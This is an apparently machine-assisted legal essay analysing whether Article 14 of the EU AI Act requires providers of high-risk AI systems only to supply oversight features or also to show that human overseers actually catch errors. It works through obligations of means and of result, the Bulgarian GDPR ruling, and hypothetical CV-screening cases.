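# Design-based and outcome-based tests of effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

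## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages and some do not apply yet. The Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few uses, sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems, and applies light rules or none to most other uses. One of the requirements for high-risk systems is human oversight under Article 14, which means people must be able to follow what a system is doing, question it, overrule it and switch it off.

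A developer can prove that an override button works, but it is much harder to prove that the person overseeing the system will press it at the right moment. The wording of Article 14 is unclear on whether anyone has to prove this.

### Which systems, and whose duties

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first depends on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A 2026 amendment narrowed this test slightly by excluding components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

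The other way for a system to count as high-risk is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Only the particular uses listed in each area count, such as filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness or watching students for cheating in exams. A provider can still argue that its system poses no significant risk because it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text of these rules and the definitions of the parties.

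Most duties fall on the provider. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a tool for ranking job applicants to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The recruiter whom the chain assigns to monitor the rankings is the overseer.

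One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring system for its own use. A deployer can also take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system it bought, or substantially modifies that system.

The Act follows the EU's product safety model, the one behind the CE marking on toys and electrical goods. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before sale, the provider shows through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements, then applies the CE marking. After sale, the provider must collect and review experience from use (post-market monitoring), while a national market surveillance authority checks systems on the market and can order them corrected or withdrawn.

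Human oversight fits this model less well than a lift's brake does. An engineer can test the brake before the lift leaves the factory, but the person who oversees an AI system works for another company, may not yet have the job when the system goes on sale, and works to a schedule that the provider never sees.

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* is an online copy of the provision's current wording, based on the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026. It marks every passage that the 2026 amendment changed and shows no changes to Article 14.

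Paragraph 1 contains the basic requirement. High-risk systems must be designed and developed, including their human-machine interfaces, so that they can be "effectively overseen" by natural persons for as long as they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively", and much of the legal argument is about what that word means. Paragraph 1 is worded as a requirement on the system, but Article 16 makes it the provider's duty by requiring providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply.

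Under paragraph 2, human oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Better data and accuracy should already have removed the errors they can, and the overseer watches for the rest.

The paragraph requires providers to plan for risks from two kinds of use. The first is use for the intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The second is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that can be predicted from how people behave.

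Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A provider may rely on one or both of two kinds of measure. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where that is technically feasible. For the applicant-ranking tool, an example might be a screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has noted a view of their own. The deployer carries out the second kind, such as having a second recruiter reread a sample of the rejections, but the provider must still identify these measures before sale.

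Paragraph 4 is the longest and the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
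- decide in a given case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, through a stop button or a similar procedure.

The second item on the list concerns awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on an automated system's output. The drafters singled out systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. These systems make over-reliance easy. When the ranking tool puts an applicant at number 340, the recruiter can open the file and disagree, but that takes time, and the recruiter has already seen the number and knows that 339 applicants rank higher. Whether people who know about automation bias resist it is an empirical question.

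These five abilities differ in how they can be checked. An inspector can test a stop button or an override by using it. Understanding, awareness and correct interpretation are in the overseer's head. The provider can supply instructions, warnings and explanation displays that should produce them, but nobody can confirm from the product alone that these materials have worked.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, so how much a provider must supply depends on the system. A stop button matters much more for software that controls traffic signals than for software that ranks a batch of job applications once a week, where a recruiter can close the window and mainly needs to be able to reverse a bad ranking.

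Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not expressly require testing how well overseers perform with the system. Anyone who thinks the provider must supply evidence of this performance has to derive that duty from the word "effectively", from the purpose in paragraph 2 or from other parts of the Act.

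### The deployer's share

The deployer, not the provider, chooses the overseers, trains them day to day and decides how many cases they handle. *Article 26*, which the European Commission reproduces online, governs these decisions. Its paragraph 2 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Authority is easily overlooked. A junior recruiter may understand the ranking tool well and still be unable to overrule it if every departure from the ranking needs a manager's signature. The deployer's signature requirement then makes the provider's working override useless. Support presumably includes time, though Article 26 gives no figure for that either.

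Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could lead to a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. Within these limits, they are free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A provider can therefore recommend that each recruiter review no more than fifty applications a day, but the chain largely decides how to staff its recruitment office.

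The provider and the deployer thus both shape oversight under the Act. When a recruiter misses a wrong ranking, the cause may be a confusing screen that the provider designed, a workload of four hundred files a day that the deployer set, or, often, some of each.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Under the Act as first adopted, they and the other high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

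The reason given in its preamble is that neither the national authorities that will enforce the rules nor the harmonised standards were ready. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Providers therefore had no harmonised standard on oversight to consult about what "effectively overseen" means in engineering terms.

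Some systems will be exempt from Article 14 for longer than the two dates suggest. If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, once one unit has lawfully gone on sale, the provider may keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years. Software seldom goes that long without substantial changes, so the exemption may matter less than it appears to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

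Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. Corresponding requirements are to come through each sector's own legislation. For other regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Commission can limit particular requirements of the Act, including Article 14, where the product's own law already gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Article 14 therefore applies most clearly to the Annex III systems, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing.

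The first date on which Article 14 applies is still a year away, so no authority or court has applied it yet. There are therefore no decisions, fines or product withdrawal orders to show what makes oversight effective.

Official guidance has so far dealt with the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. It can help only as evidence for the exemption for minor tasks, for instance by showing that the system merely does preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider cannot qualify for that exemption just by adding a human to the process.

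The European Commission had not published the final guidelines by early December 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, it extended its consultation to 23 July and committed to adopting the final text by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be legally binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission leaves the high-risk requirements themselves to separate guidelines.

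So a provider preparing for December 2027 has little to rely on beyond the text of the Act. Suppose the software firm does everything that paragraph 4 lists. Its manual describes the tool's weaknesses, a warning about automation bias appears at every login, and each ranking comes with an explanation and can be reversed with one click. The supermarket chain appoints a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the tool. Over the first year, the tool wrongly places several hundred qualified applicants at the bottom of the list, and the log shows that the recruiter never reversed a ranking. Has the provider complied with Article 14?

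## Obligations of means, obligations of result, and three tests of oversight

A lawyer would first ask what kind of duty the software firm has. A party breaches an obligation of means only if it fails to take suitable steps, whereas it breaches an obligation of result if it doesn't bring about the stated result, however hard it tried. If Article 14 imposes an obligation of means, the firm's manual, warnings and one-click reversals may well be enough. But if the firm has to ensure that errors are caught, a year in which the recruiter reversed nothing looks like a breach.

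### The doctor and the carrier

The French jurist René Demogue proposed the distinction between obligations of means and obligations of result in 1925 to sort contractual promises. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, reports that many other legal systems borrowed it. The article argues that sorting obligations by the aim behind them has no sound basis, because contracts bind through the objective exchange between the parties, which is the same for every obligation. The distinction has lasted largely because it helps to settle who has to prove what.

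The usual example of an obligation of means is a doctor's obligation to a patient. The University of Texas School of Law's *Nicolas v. Mercier* (1936) translates the French judgment that settled the point. The court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive treatment that, barring exceptional circumstances, conforms to the state of medical science, but does not promise a cure. A patient who stays ill therefore has no claim on that ground alone and must show what the doctor did wrong.

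A carrier's obligation is stricter. It has to deliver the goods, and since 1911 French courts have also held that it must bring its passengers to their destination safe and sound. A passenger who boards healthy and arrives with a broken leg does not have to identify a mistake by the driver, because the injury shows that the carrier did not achieve the required result. The carrier then has to show an excuse, such as an event outside its control.

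UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for harmonising private law, included both duties in its Principles of International Commercial Contracts. Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* is an online copy with the official comments. Under Article 5.1.4, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make. In one illustration, a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 clearly fails to perform. Another distributor, who promises only its best efforts to expand sales, complies by advertising, visiting customers and providing proper service, whatever the final figure.

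According to the comments, these two duties do not cover every situation, and one contract can contain both. A firm repairing a machine may owe only best efforts on the general quality of the repair but a definite result on replacing certain parts.

### Applying the contract factors to Article 14

Article 5.1.5 of the Principles lists four factors for deciding which duty a party has taken on: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The Principles are meant for commercial contracts, and no court has to apply them to the AI Act. But the factors are sensible grounds for deciding whether to hold someone to a result, and they can be applied to Article 14 as a trial.

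The wording of Article 14 supports both an obligation of means and an obligation of result. Unilex contrasts a builder who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" with one who undertakes to try. Paragraph 2 of Article 14, under which oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, resembles the promise to try. Paragraph 1 does not, because it requires a system that people can effectively oversee, rather than an attempt to build one. Paragraph 5, which requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, comes closest to a guarantee because, in the European Commission's copy of the text, the measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act without that check.

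Price is little help in classifying the Act's obligations, because the Act is not a contract. The comments treat a penalty for missing a result as a sign that the party promised that result. The Act also has penalties, but they punish breaches of its obligations, so one has to know what an obligation requires before inferring anything from the penalty.

On risk, the comments contrast a satellite launch with a delivery of steel. If 22% of past launches failed, nobody can expect the space agency to guarantee an orbit, so it owes only the diligence that the technology allows. A seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has to deliver that amount on that date. Fitting an override to a ranking tool is like delivering steel, while getting a recruiter to notice the few wrong rankings among hundreds of correct ones is more like launching a satellite. Article 14 may therefore contain both kinds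 of duty, as the repair contract does.

The other party's influence is the factor that most favours providers. In the illustration, a company agrees to teach a customer's engineers a new chemical process. It cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends on whether the customer sends them to the sessions and on their competence and attention. An AI provider is in much the same position, because it writes the training material but the deployer chooses who reads it.

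The two cases differ, however, in who bears the loss. A customer who sends inattentive engineers bears it themselves, which is partly why it seems fair to relax the other party's duty. When a recruiter misses a wrong ranking, the loss falls on a job applicant who chose neither the tool nor the recruiter. That is a reason to make someone answer for the result, but it could be the deployer, which has its own duties under Article 26, rather than the provider.

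EU lawyers also use "result" in an unrelated sense. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a directive binds Member States "as to the result to be achieved" but lets them choose the form and methods, which divides the work between the EU and national legislatures. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly without national implementing legislation. Whether a law is a directive or a regulation does not show whether a company owes effort or success.

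### The Bulgarian tax agency case

There are no rulings on Article 14, and the nearest EU precedent is about data security. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations that control personal data to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect them. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it were online. The leak affected more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued, including a woman who sought 1,000 leva (about €510) for her fear that someone would misuse her data. The Bulgarian court asked whether the leak was enough to show that the agency's measures had not been appropriate.

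In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), Case C-340/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a data breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", from which the court inferred that the legislature wanted to reduce the risk of breaches and did not think it could be eliminated. The GDPR also expects controllers, the organisations responsible for the data, to be able to demonstrate that their measures are appropriate, which would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

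So far this is an obligation of means, but the rest of the judgment makes it strict. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effectiveness if victims had to prove that the measures were inadequate. National courts must examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and "their practical effects on the level of security", not just how the controller intended to comply. An expert's report in the controller's favour does not automatically settle the matter, and a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing out that the hackers were outsiders.

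SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) reports the earlier opinion of the court's legal adviser, who described the controller's position as liability for presumed fault. This position falls somewhere between the doctor's and the carrier's, because liability still depends on fault but the defendant has to disprove it. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls the ruling the court's first specifically on these requirements.

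The court's reasoning about risk should carry over to Article 14 fairly well. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks" and aim to "prevent or minimise" them, so the aim here is also to reduce risk. One error that a recruiter misses should not be enough to prove a breach. The court's insistence on practical effects also seems transferable, because a court that looks beyond the paperwork to decide whether measures are "appropriate" has little reason not to do so when deciding whether a system can be "effectively" overseen.

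The rule on proof is harder to apply to AI providers, who may not carry the same burden, because the court derived it from the GDPR's accountability provisions. The GDPR also lists regular testing of the measures' effectiveness among the steps to take where appropriate, but Article 14 does not. In addition, the Bulgarian agency ran the system that leaked, whereas an AI provider sells a system for another organisation to oversee.

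The evidence also differs, because a hack is usually a single event caused by someone trying to defeat the security, while human oversight produces a long series of ordinary decisions from which a rate of missed errors can be calculated. The court's refusal to fault the agency for one breach therefore does little to help a provider whose overseers missed all of several hundred errors.

### A result that belongs to the product

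Calling Article 14 an obligation of result would not settle the firm's case either, because the firm might owe one of two results. One is that recruiters catch the tool's errors. The other, and the only one in paragraph 1, is that the system "can be effectively overseen", which is a property of the product.

Child-resistant medicine caps show the difference. The manufacturer has to produce a cap that most small children cannot open. If they can open it, the cap fails, however carefully the engineers worked. But the manufacturer does not guarantee that no child will ever swallow the pills, since a parent may leave the bottle open on a table. Child resistance also depends on human behaviour, so testers cannot confirm it from a drawing of the cap. They give closed containers to a group of children and count how many open them.

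EU product law gives some support for treating "effectively overseen" as a property of this sort. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out the common framework for product legislation on which the AI Act is modelled. Under recital 11, essential requirements should be precise enough to create binding obligations, and it should be possible to assess conformity with them even without harmonised standards. The recital is advice to lawmakers and does not make Article 14 precise. Still, it favours a reading on which an assessor could examine a system before sale and determine whether it has the required property, though it does not specify how.

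### Three tests

The possibilities are easier to compare if the firm's tool only screens CVs. It recommends inviting or rejecting each applicant. A human reviewer at the supermarket chain sees the CV, the recommendation and the reasons for it, then confirms or reverses the recommendation. The job advertisement lists fixed requirements, so one can check afterwards which applicants met them, and rejecting an applicant who did is an error.

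Under a design-based test, the provider complies if it has built in or specified suitable oversight features. An assessor would look for a reversal button, a display of reasons, a warning about automation bias and instructions on workload, all of which can be checked before sale. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly the assessor reads "suitable". A lax assessor checks only that the features are present, while a strict one asks whether they are likely to work for this task, given what is known about how people use screens.

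Under a performance test, the provider complies if trials have shown that representative overseers catch errors when they use the system under realistic conditions. The provider might recruit people similar to the chain's reviewers, give them a normal day's files that include some recommendations known to be wrong, and measure the share of those they reverse, which is the detection rate. The provider also needs to measure how often they reverse correct recommendations, since a reviewer who reverses everything catches every error. This test, too, can take place before sale, but someone has to decide who is representative, which conditions are realistic and how many errors overseers must catch.

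Under an outcome-based test, the provider complies only if overseers catch errors once the system is in use. Under the strict form of the test, a single harmful error that overseers miss is a breach. Under a milder form, compliance depends on the detection rate over a period, such as a year. In both forms, the evidence comes after sale and reflects how the deployer runs its recruitment office as well as how the provider built the tool.

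Under the design-based test, Article 14 is an obligation of means, at least for catching errors, though a system whose stop button does not work fails all three tests. Under the performance test, it is an obligation to deliver a product with a certain property, and under the outcome-based test, it is an obligation to have errors caught.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses a similar choice, between checklists and empirical testing. Its sample checklist items include whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. Such a list is easy to apply but hard to finish, because one could always add items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and make each more specific. An organisation could also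 satisfy the list without its oversight reducing any risk.

Empirical testing answers that objection but has its own difficulties. Langer and colleagues describe a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Such studies need trained researchers, and the results may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements cannot be measured at all. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so researchers may have no agreed answer to compare with the overseer's decision.

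They suggest combining the two methods, using empirical tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This is sensible, but they do not say which results count as unclear. If ticking every box counts as a clear result, the software firm would never reach the empirical tests.

### Two accounts of effective oversight

Legal and psychological work on the word "effective" tends to describe the overseer's situation more than any score. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective, on their account, if and only if four conditions hold:

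- causal power: the overseer can really change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would avert it;
- self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

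Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

This test is not outcome-based, because a CV reviewer could meet all four conditions and still miss a wrong rejection, or catch one by luck without meeting them. But the features listed in the provider's manual do not settle whether the conditions are met. Sterz and colleagues name sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, of which five concern technical design, six the individual overseer and five the working environment. Time pressure, for example, weakens epistemic access. In their hiring example, a human resources manager has to prevent unfair rejections but is employed to invite only the best candidates, and a better interface would not remove this conflict between roles.

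They find most of their conditions in Article 14(4). The override and the stop button give the overseer causal power and require self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output belong to epistemic access. The condition on intentions has little direct equivalent in the text. They read paragraph 1 as a minimum threshold, under which oversight measures must be "capable of achieving their risk mitigation objective". This reading is closest to the performance test, which tries to measure that capability, although they do not make compliance depend on trials. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of it a given context requires, so an authority would have to decide that in an actual case.

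The lawyer Melanie Fink covers similar ground in a 2026 commentary chapter on Article 14. Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, which summarises the chapter and a related podcast, reports that she organises the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment. Authority and comprehension roughly match causal power and epistemic access. Fink makes the environment a separate marker, while Sterz and colleagues treat it as an influence on their conditions.

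Fink reads Article 14 as requiring providers to build the conditions for effective oversight into their systems. This comes closest to a strict design-based test, because the assessor has to judge whether those conditions are good enough. The environment marker fits the test less well, since the deployer controls much of a reviewer's environment. A provider can influence that environment through the pace its software sets or the workload it specifies, but it cannot control office noise.

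Fink also raises a doubt that affects the other two tests. Leiden University reports her view that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give those affected a hearing. If a reviewer is most useful when a rejected applicant objects, a detection rate measured on case files misses much of the reviewer's value. However, paragraph 2 ties oversight to preventing or minimising risks, and a sympathetic hearing reduces the risk of wrongful rejection only if it sometimes leads to a reversal, which can be recorded and counted.

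### Five cases

The three tests give the same result in easy cases, such as a tool with no override whose errors all get through. They give different results in the five cases below, all of which involve the CV-screening tool. The tool is assumed to have every feature paragraph 4 calls for, except in the case of the poor interface.

| Case | Design-based test | Performance test | Outcome-based test |
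|---|---|---|---|
| The override works, but the provider sells the tool for use at eight seconds per file, and reviewers at that pace miss most errors | Pass on a checklist; fail if the assessor also judges the pace | Fail | Fail |
| Design and trials are sound, but the deployer cuts the reviewing staff by two thirds and errors get through | Pass | Pass, unless the cut was foreseeable | Fail |
| The interface is poor and most reviewers miss errors with it, but one gifted reviewer catches nearly all of them | Fail | Fail | Fail in the strict form if any error she misses does harm; pass in the milder form |
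| The tool makes no errors all year, and nobody has tested the reviewers | Pass | Not shown | No verdict |
| Reviewers caught 90% of errors in realistic trials, but in use one missed error does harm | Pass | Pass, if 90% is enough | Fail in the strict form; pass in the milder form if the rate holds |

A reviewer who spends eight seconds on each file gets through 450 files an hour, with time to read the recommendation but hardly the CV. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this reviewer has causal power without epistemic access. A checklist is weakest here because every item on it is present and working, so it would not detect the problem. The provider cannot blame the deployer for the pace, because it comes from the provider's own sales material and is therefore part of the intended purpose.

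In the staffing case, suppose the chain cut its reviewers from twelve to four, so each now has a third as much time for each file. The provider's instructions set a workload limit, its trials respected that limit, and the chain ignored it. An outcome-based test would hold the provider responsible for a staffing decision it did not make and may not have known about. The performance test gives a fairer result, provided that the trial conditions were realistic. Employers often buy screening software to spend less on staff. If most customers cut their reviewers after buying it, a trial at full staffing does not reflect typical use, and the provider should have planned for fewer reviewers.

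In the reverse case, the gifted reviewer might keep her own spreadsheet of the job requirements because the screen hides the tool's reasons. The chain's record would look excellent, but only while she was at work. An authority that relied on that record would credit the provider with her skill, when paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable oversight by whoever the deployer assigns.

If the tool makes no errors, the detection rate is zero out of zero, which is undefined. An authority could treat the absence of harm as a pass, but it would then be crediting the reviewers with the tool's accuracy. The record would be the same whether they read every file carefully or confirmed every recommendation without looking. Only a trial with planted errors could distinguish the two. This matters in practice because a system's ordinary operation provides less evidence about its overseers as the system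 improves.

The last case is the closest to the Bulgarian one. If reviewers detected 90% of errors in trials, they can be expected to miss one in ten, so the Court of Justice's reasoning suggests that a missed error should not by itself prove a breach. But someone still has to decide whether 90% was enough. If the tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants in a year, reviewers with that detection rate will rescue 180 of them. The other 20 will lose their chance of an interview even though the provider has passed the performance test.

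## The argument that supplying the means of oversight is enough

The software firm would want an authority to apply the design-based test, since its screening tool has every feature that paragraph 4 calls for. The firm's lawyers would argue that Article 14 requires nothing more, and they could rest the argument on five premises:

1. The wording of Article 14 concerns what people are able to do with a system, not what they achieve with it.
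2. The rule on biometric identification demands a result outright, so the lawmakers knew how to demand one and chose not to elsewhere.
3. The provider does not choose, train or pace the overseers.
4. The Act provides for systems that comply with it and still present a risk, so harm in use does not entail a breach.
5. Breaches carry fines, and an authority may fine a company only for a breach that the company could have foreseen.

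The lawyers could conclude from these premises that a missed error does not by itself put the provider in breach. They could also draw the more ambitious conclusion that the provider never has to show that its features help reviewers catch errors, but the premises support that much less strongly.

### 1. The wording

Paragraph 1 requires a system that people "can" effectively oversee, and a system can meet that requirement even if people don't use their ability to oversee it. Under paragraph 4, overseers "are enabled" to understand the system, interpret its output and override it. A reviewer who could have reversed a wrong rejection but didn't was still enabled to do so. Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, and it can have that aim without achieving it.

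The European Commission similarly writes, in the summary above its online copy of the article, that high-risk systems must be "designed to allow human oversight during their operation". The summary has no legal force and omits the word "effectively", which opponents of this reading rely on.

In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) examine the provisional agreement, the compromise text that the EU institutions negotiated before adopting the Act. They conclude that the duty to enable correct interpretation of the output only requires the provider's measures to make correct interpretation possible.

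The Act's official language versions are equally authoritative, but they differ slightly here. The French paragraph 4 gives overseers "la possibilité" of understanding and overriding the system. This wording favours providers, because a firm could claim to have given every reviewer that possibility by sending a manual. The German version requires overseers to be "in der Lage" (actually in a position) to do these things, which is harder to claim of reviewers who have read the manual and still misread the scores. Neither phrase is decisive, because the Court of Justice looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law when language versions diverge. But the English, French and German versions all describe an ability, and none requires overseers to catch errors.

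This strongly supports the modest conclusion but gives much less support to the ambitious one, because an ability is a fact about people. Giving a child a leaflet about swimming does not enable the child to swim, and the way to find out whether the child can swim is to watch them in the water. The firm's lawyers could reply that paragraph 4 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that the lawmakers lowered their demands on overseers during drafting.

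The legislators lowered the requirements for both understanding and monitoring. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 called for measures enabling overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. As Griesel and Matschak recount, the European Parliament asked in 2023 for a sufficient understanding, since a complete one would hardly be feasible for partly autonomous systems. The final text requires that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". In the 2021 version, overseers would monitor the system so that signs of anomalies "can be detected and addressed as soon as possible". In the final text, they monitor it "in view of detecting and addressing" anomalies, which makes detecting and addressing them the aim of monitoring rather than its result.

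The lower standard still requires something of reviewers, and it may be easier to test than the one it replaced. Nobody can check whether a reviewer fully understands a large neural network, because nobody fully understands one. But if the screening tool tended to misread CVs with a gap for parental leave, a researcher could quickly find out whether reviewers knew this and whether they took a second look at such CVs.

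One drafting change also went against providers. Parliament wanted paragraph 1 to require effective oversight only "as proportionate to the risks", but the negotiators moved proportionality to the later paragraphs, where it governs the choice of measures and the listed abilities. The words "effectively overseen" in paragraph 1 have no such qualifier.

The lawyers might also point to stricter ideas that never became law. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission suggested that some outputs should take effect only after a human had reviewed and validated them. Griesel and Matschak find no such general rule in Article 14. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief written while the Act was still a proposal, recommended revising Article 14 and testing empirically whether human oversight is suited to preventing harm. The final article contains no express testing requirement. That omission is weak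 evidence, however, because it doesn't show that lawmakers considered the recommendation and rejected it.

### 2. The contrast with biometric identification

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as a stadium's cameras matching a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. The oversight measures must be "such as to ensure" that the stadium takes no action on the match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. On this argument, the lawmakers' use of "ensure" in paragraph 5 shows that they meant something weaker by "enabled" in paragraph 4.

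The word "ensure" in paragraph 5 proves little, because under paragraph 3 the oversight measures also "shall be ensured" by building them into the system or identifying them for the deployer. The important difference is that paragraph 3 requires the provider to ensure that measures exist, while paragraph 5 requires it to ensure that two people confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

Even paragraph 5 therefore requires a procedure, not a correct answer. If two guards look at the same blurry image, accept the system's match and turn away the wrong man, the stadium has still followed the rule. Recital 73 of the Act suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. A provider could meet much of the requirement by locking the screen until two people have logged in and confirmed the match, and an inspector could test that lock before the system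 is sold.

How many errors the procedure catches depends partly on whether the two guards make the same mistakes. If each guard recognises 90% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only 1% of them, but the figure could be close to 10% if both misjudge the same blurry images. The drafters seem to have had this in mind when they required the two people to verify the match "separately", a word that does not appear in Griesel and Matschak's account of the 2021 proposal. But separate checks do not guarantee unrelated mistakes, since both guards see the same picture and perhaps the same confidence score.

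The requirement also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore be exempt from a rule that private organisations have to follow.

The contrast is more than enough to support the lawyers' modest conclusion. If the lawmakers did not require correct answers even in paragraph 5, the strictest paragraph of Article 14, they can hardly have required them in the others. But paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the general requirements and gives no guidance on how a provider shows that it has met them. A firm that sells the stadium its cameras must still enable the guards to interpret a match correctly, and whether it has done so is as unclear as it was with the CV reviewers.

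### 3. Control over the overseers

If one of the supermarket chain's reviewers confirms a wrong rejection because she slept badly, the software firm could not have prevented it.

Psychological research supports the lawyers here. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list the factors that researchers think cause automation bias, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for outcomes, workload, task complexity, the social environment, the interface and the information it presents. They conclude that the provider cannot control all of these. The provider does control the design of the system, the interface and the instructions, which are arguably the factors that the duty on automation bias addresses.

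The drafting history also supports this argument. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament wanted providers to ensure that overseers were specifically made aware of automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The negotiators replaced this with a general duty on AI literacy, which for providers covered only their own staff and others operating systems on their behalf. Griesel and Matschak think this restriction makes sense, because a provider can instruct its own people but not a customer's.

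Lawyers who make this argument would have to answer recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), under which the provider's measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the competence, training and authority they need. The German technology association VDE follows the recital closely in its guide to Article 14, where it tells providers to ensure that overseers have proper skills and authority. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not add a duty to it. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for finding competent people, and a provider could satisfy the recital by specifying the training that overseers need.

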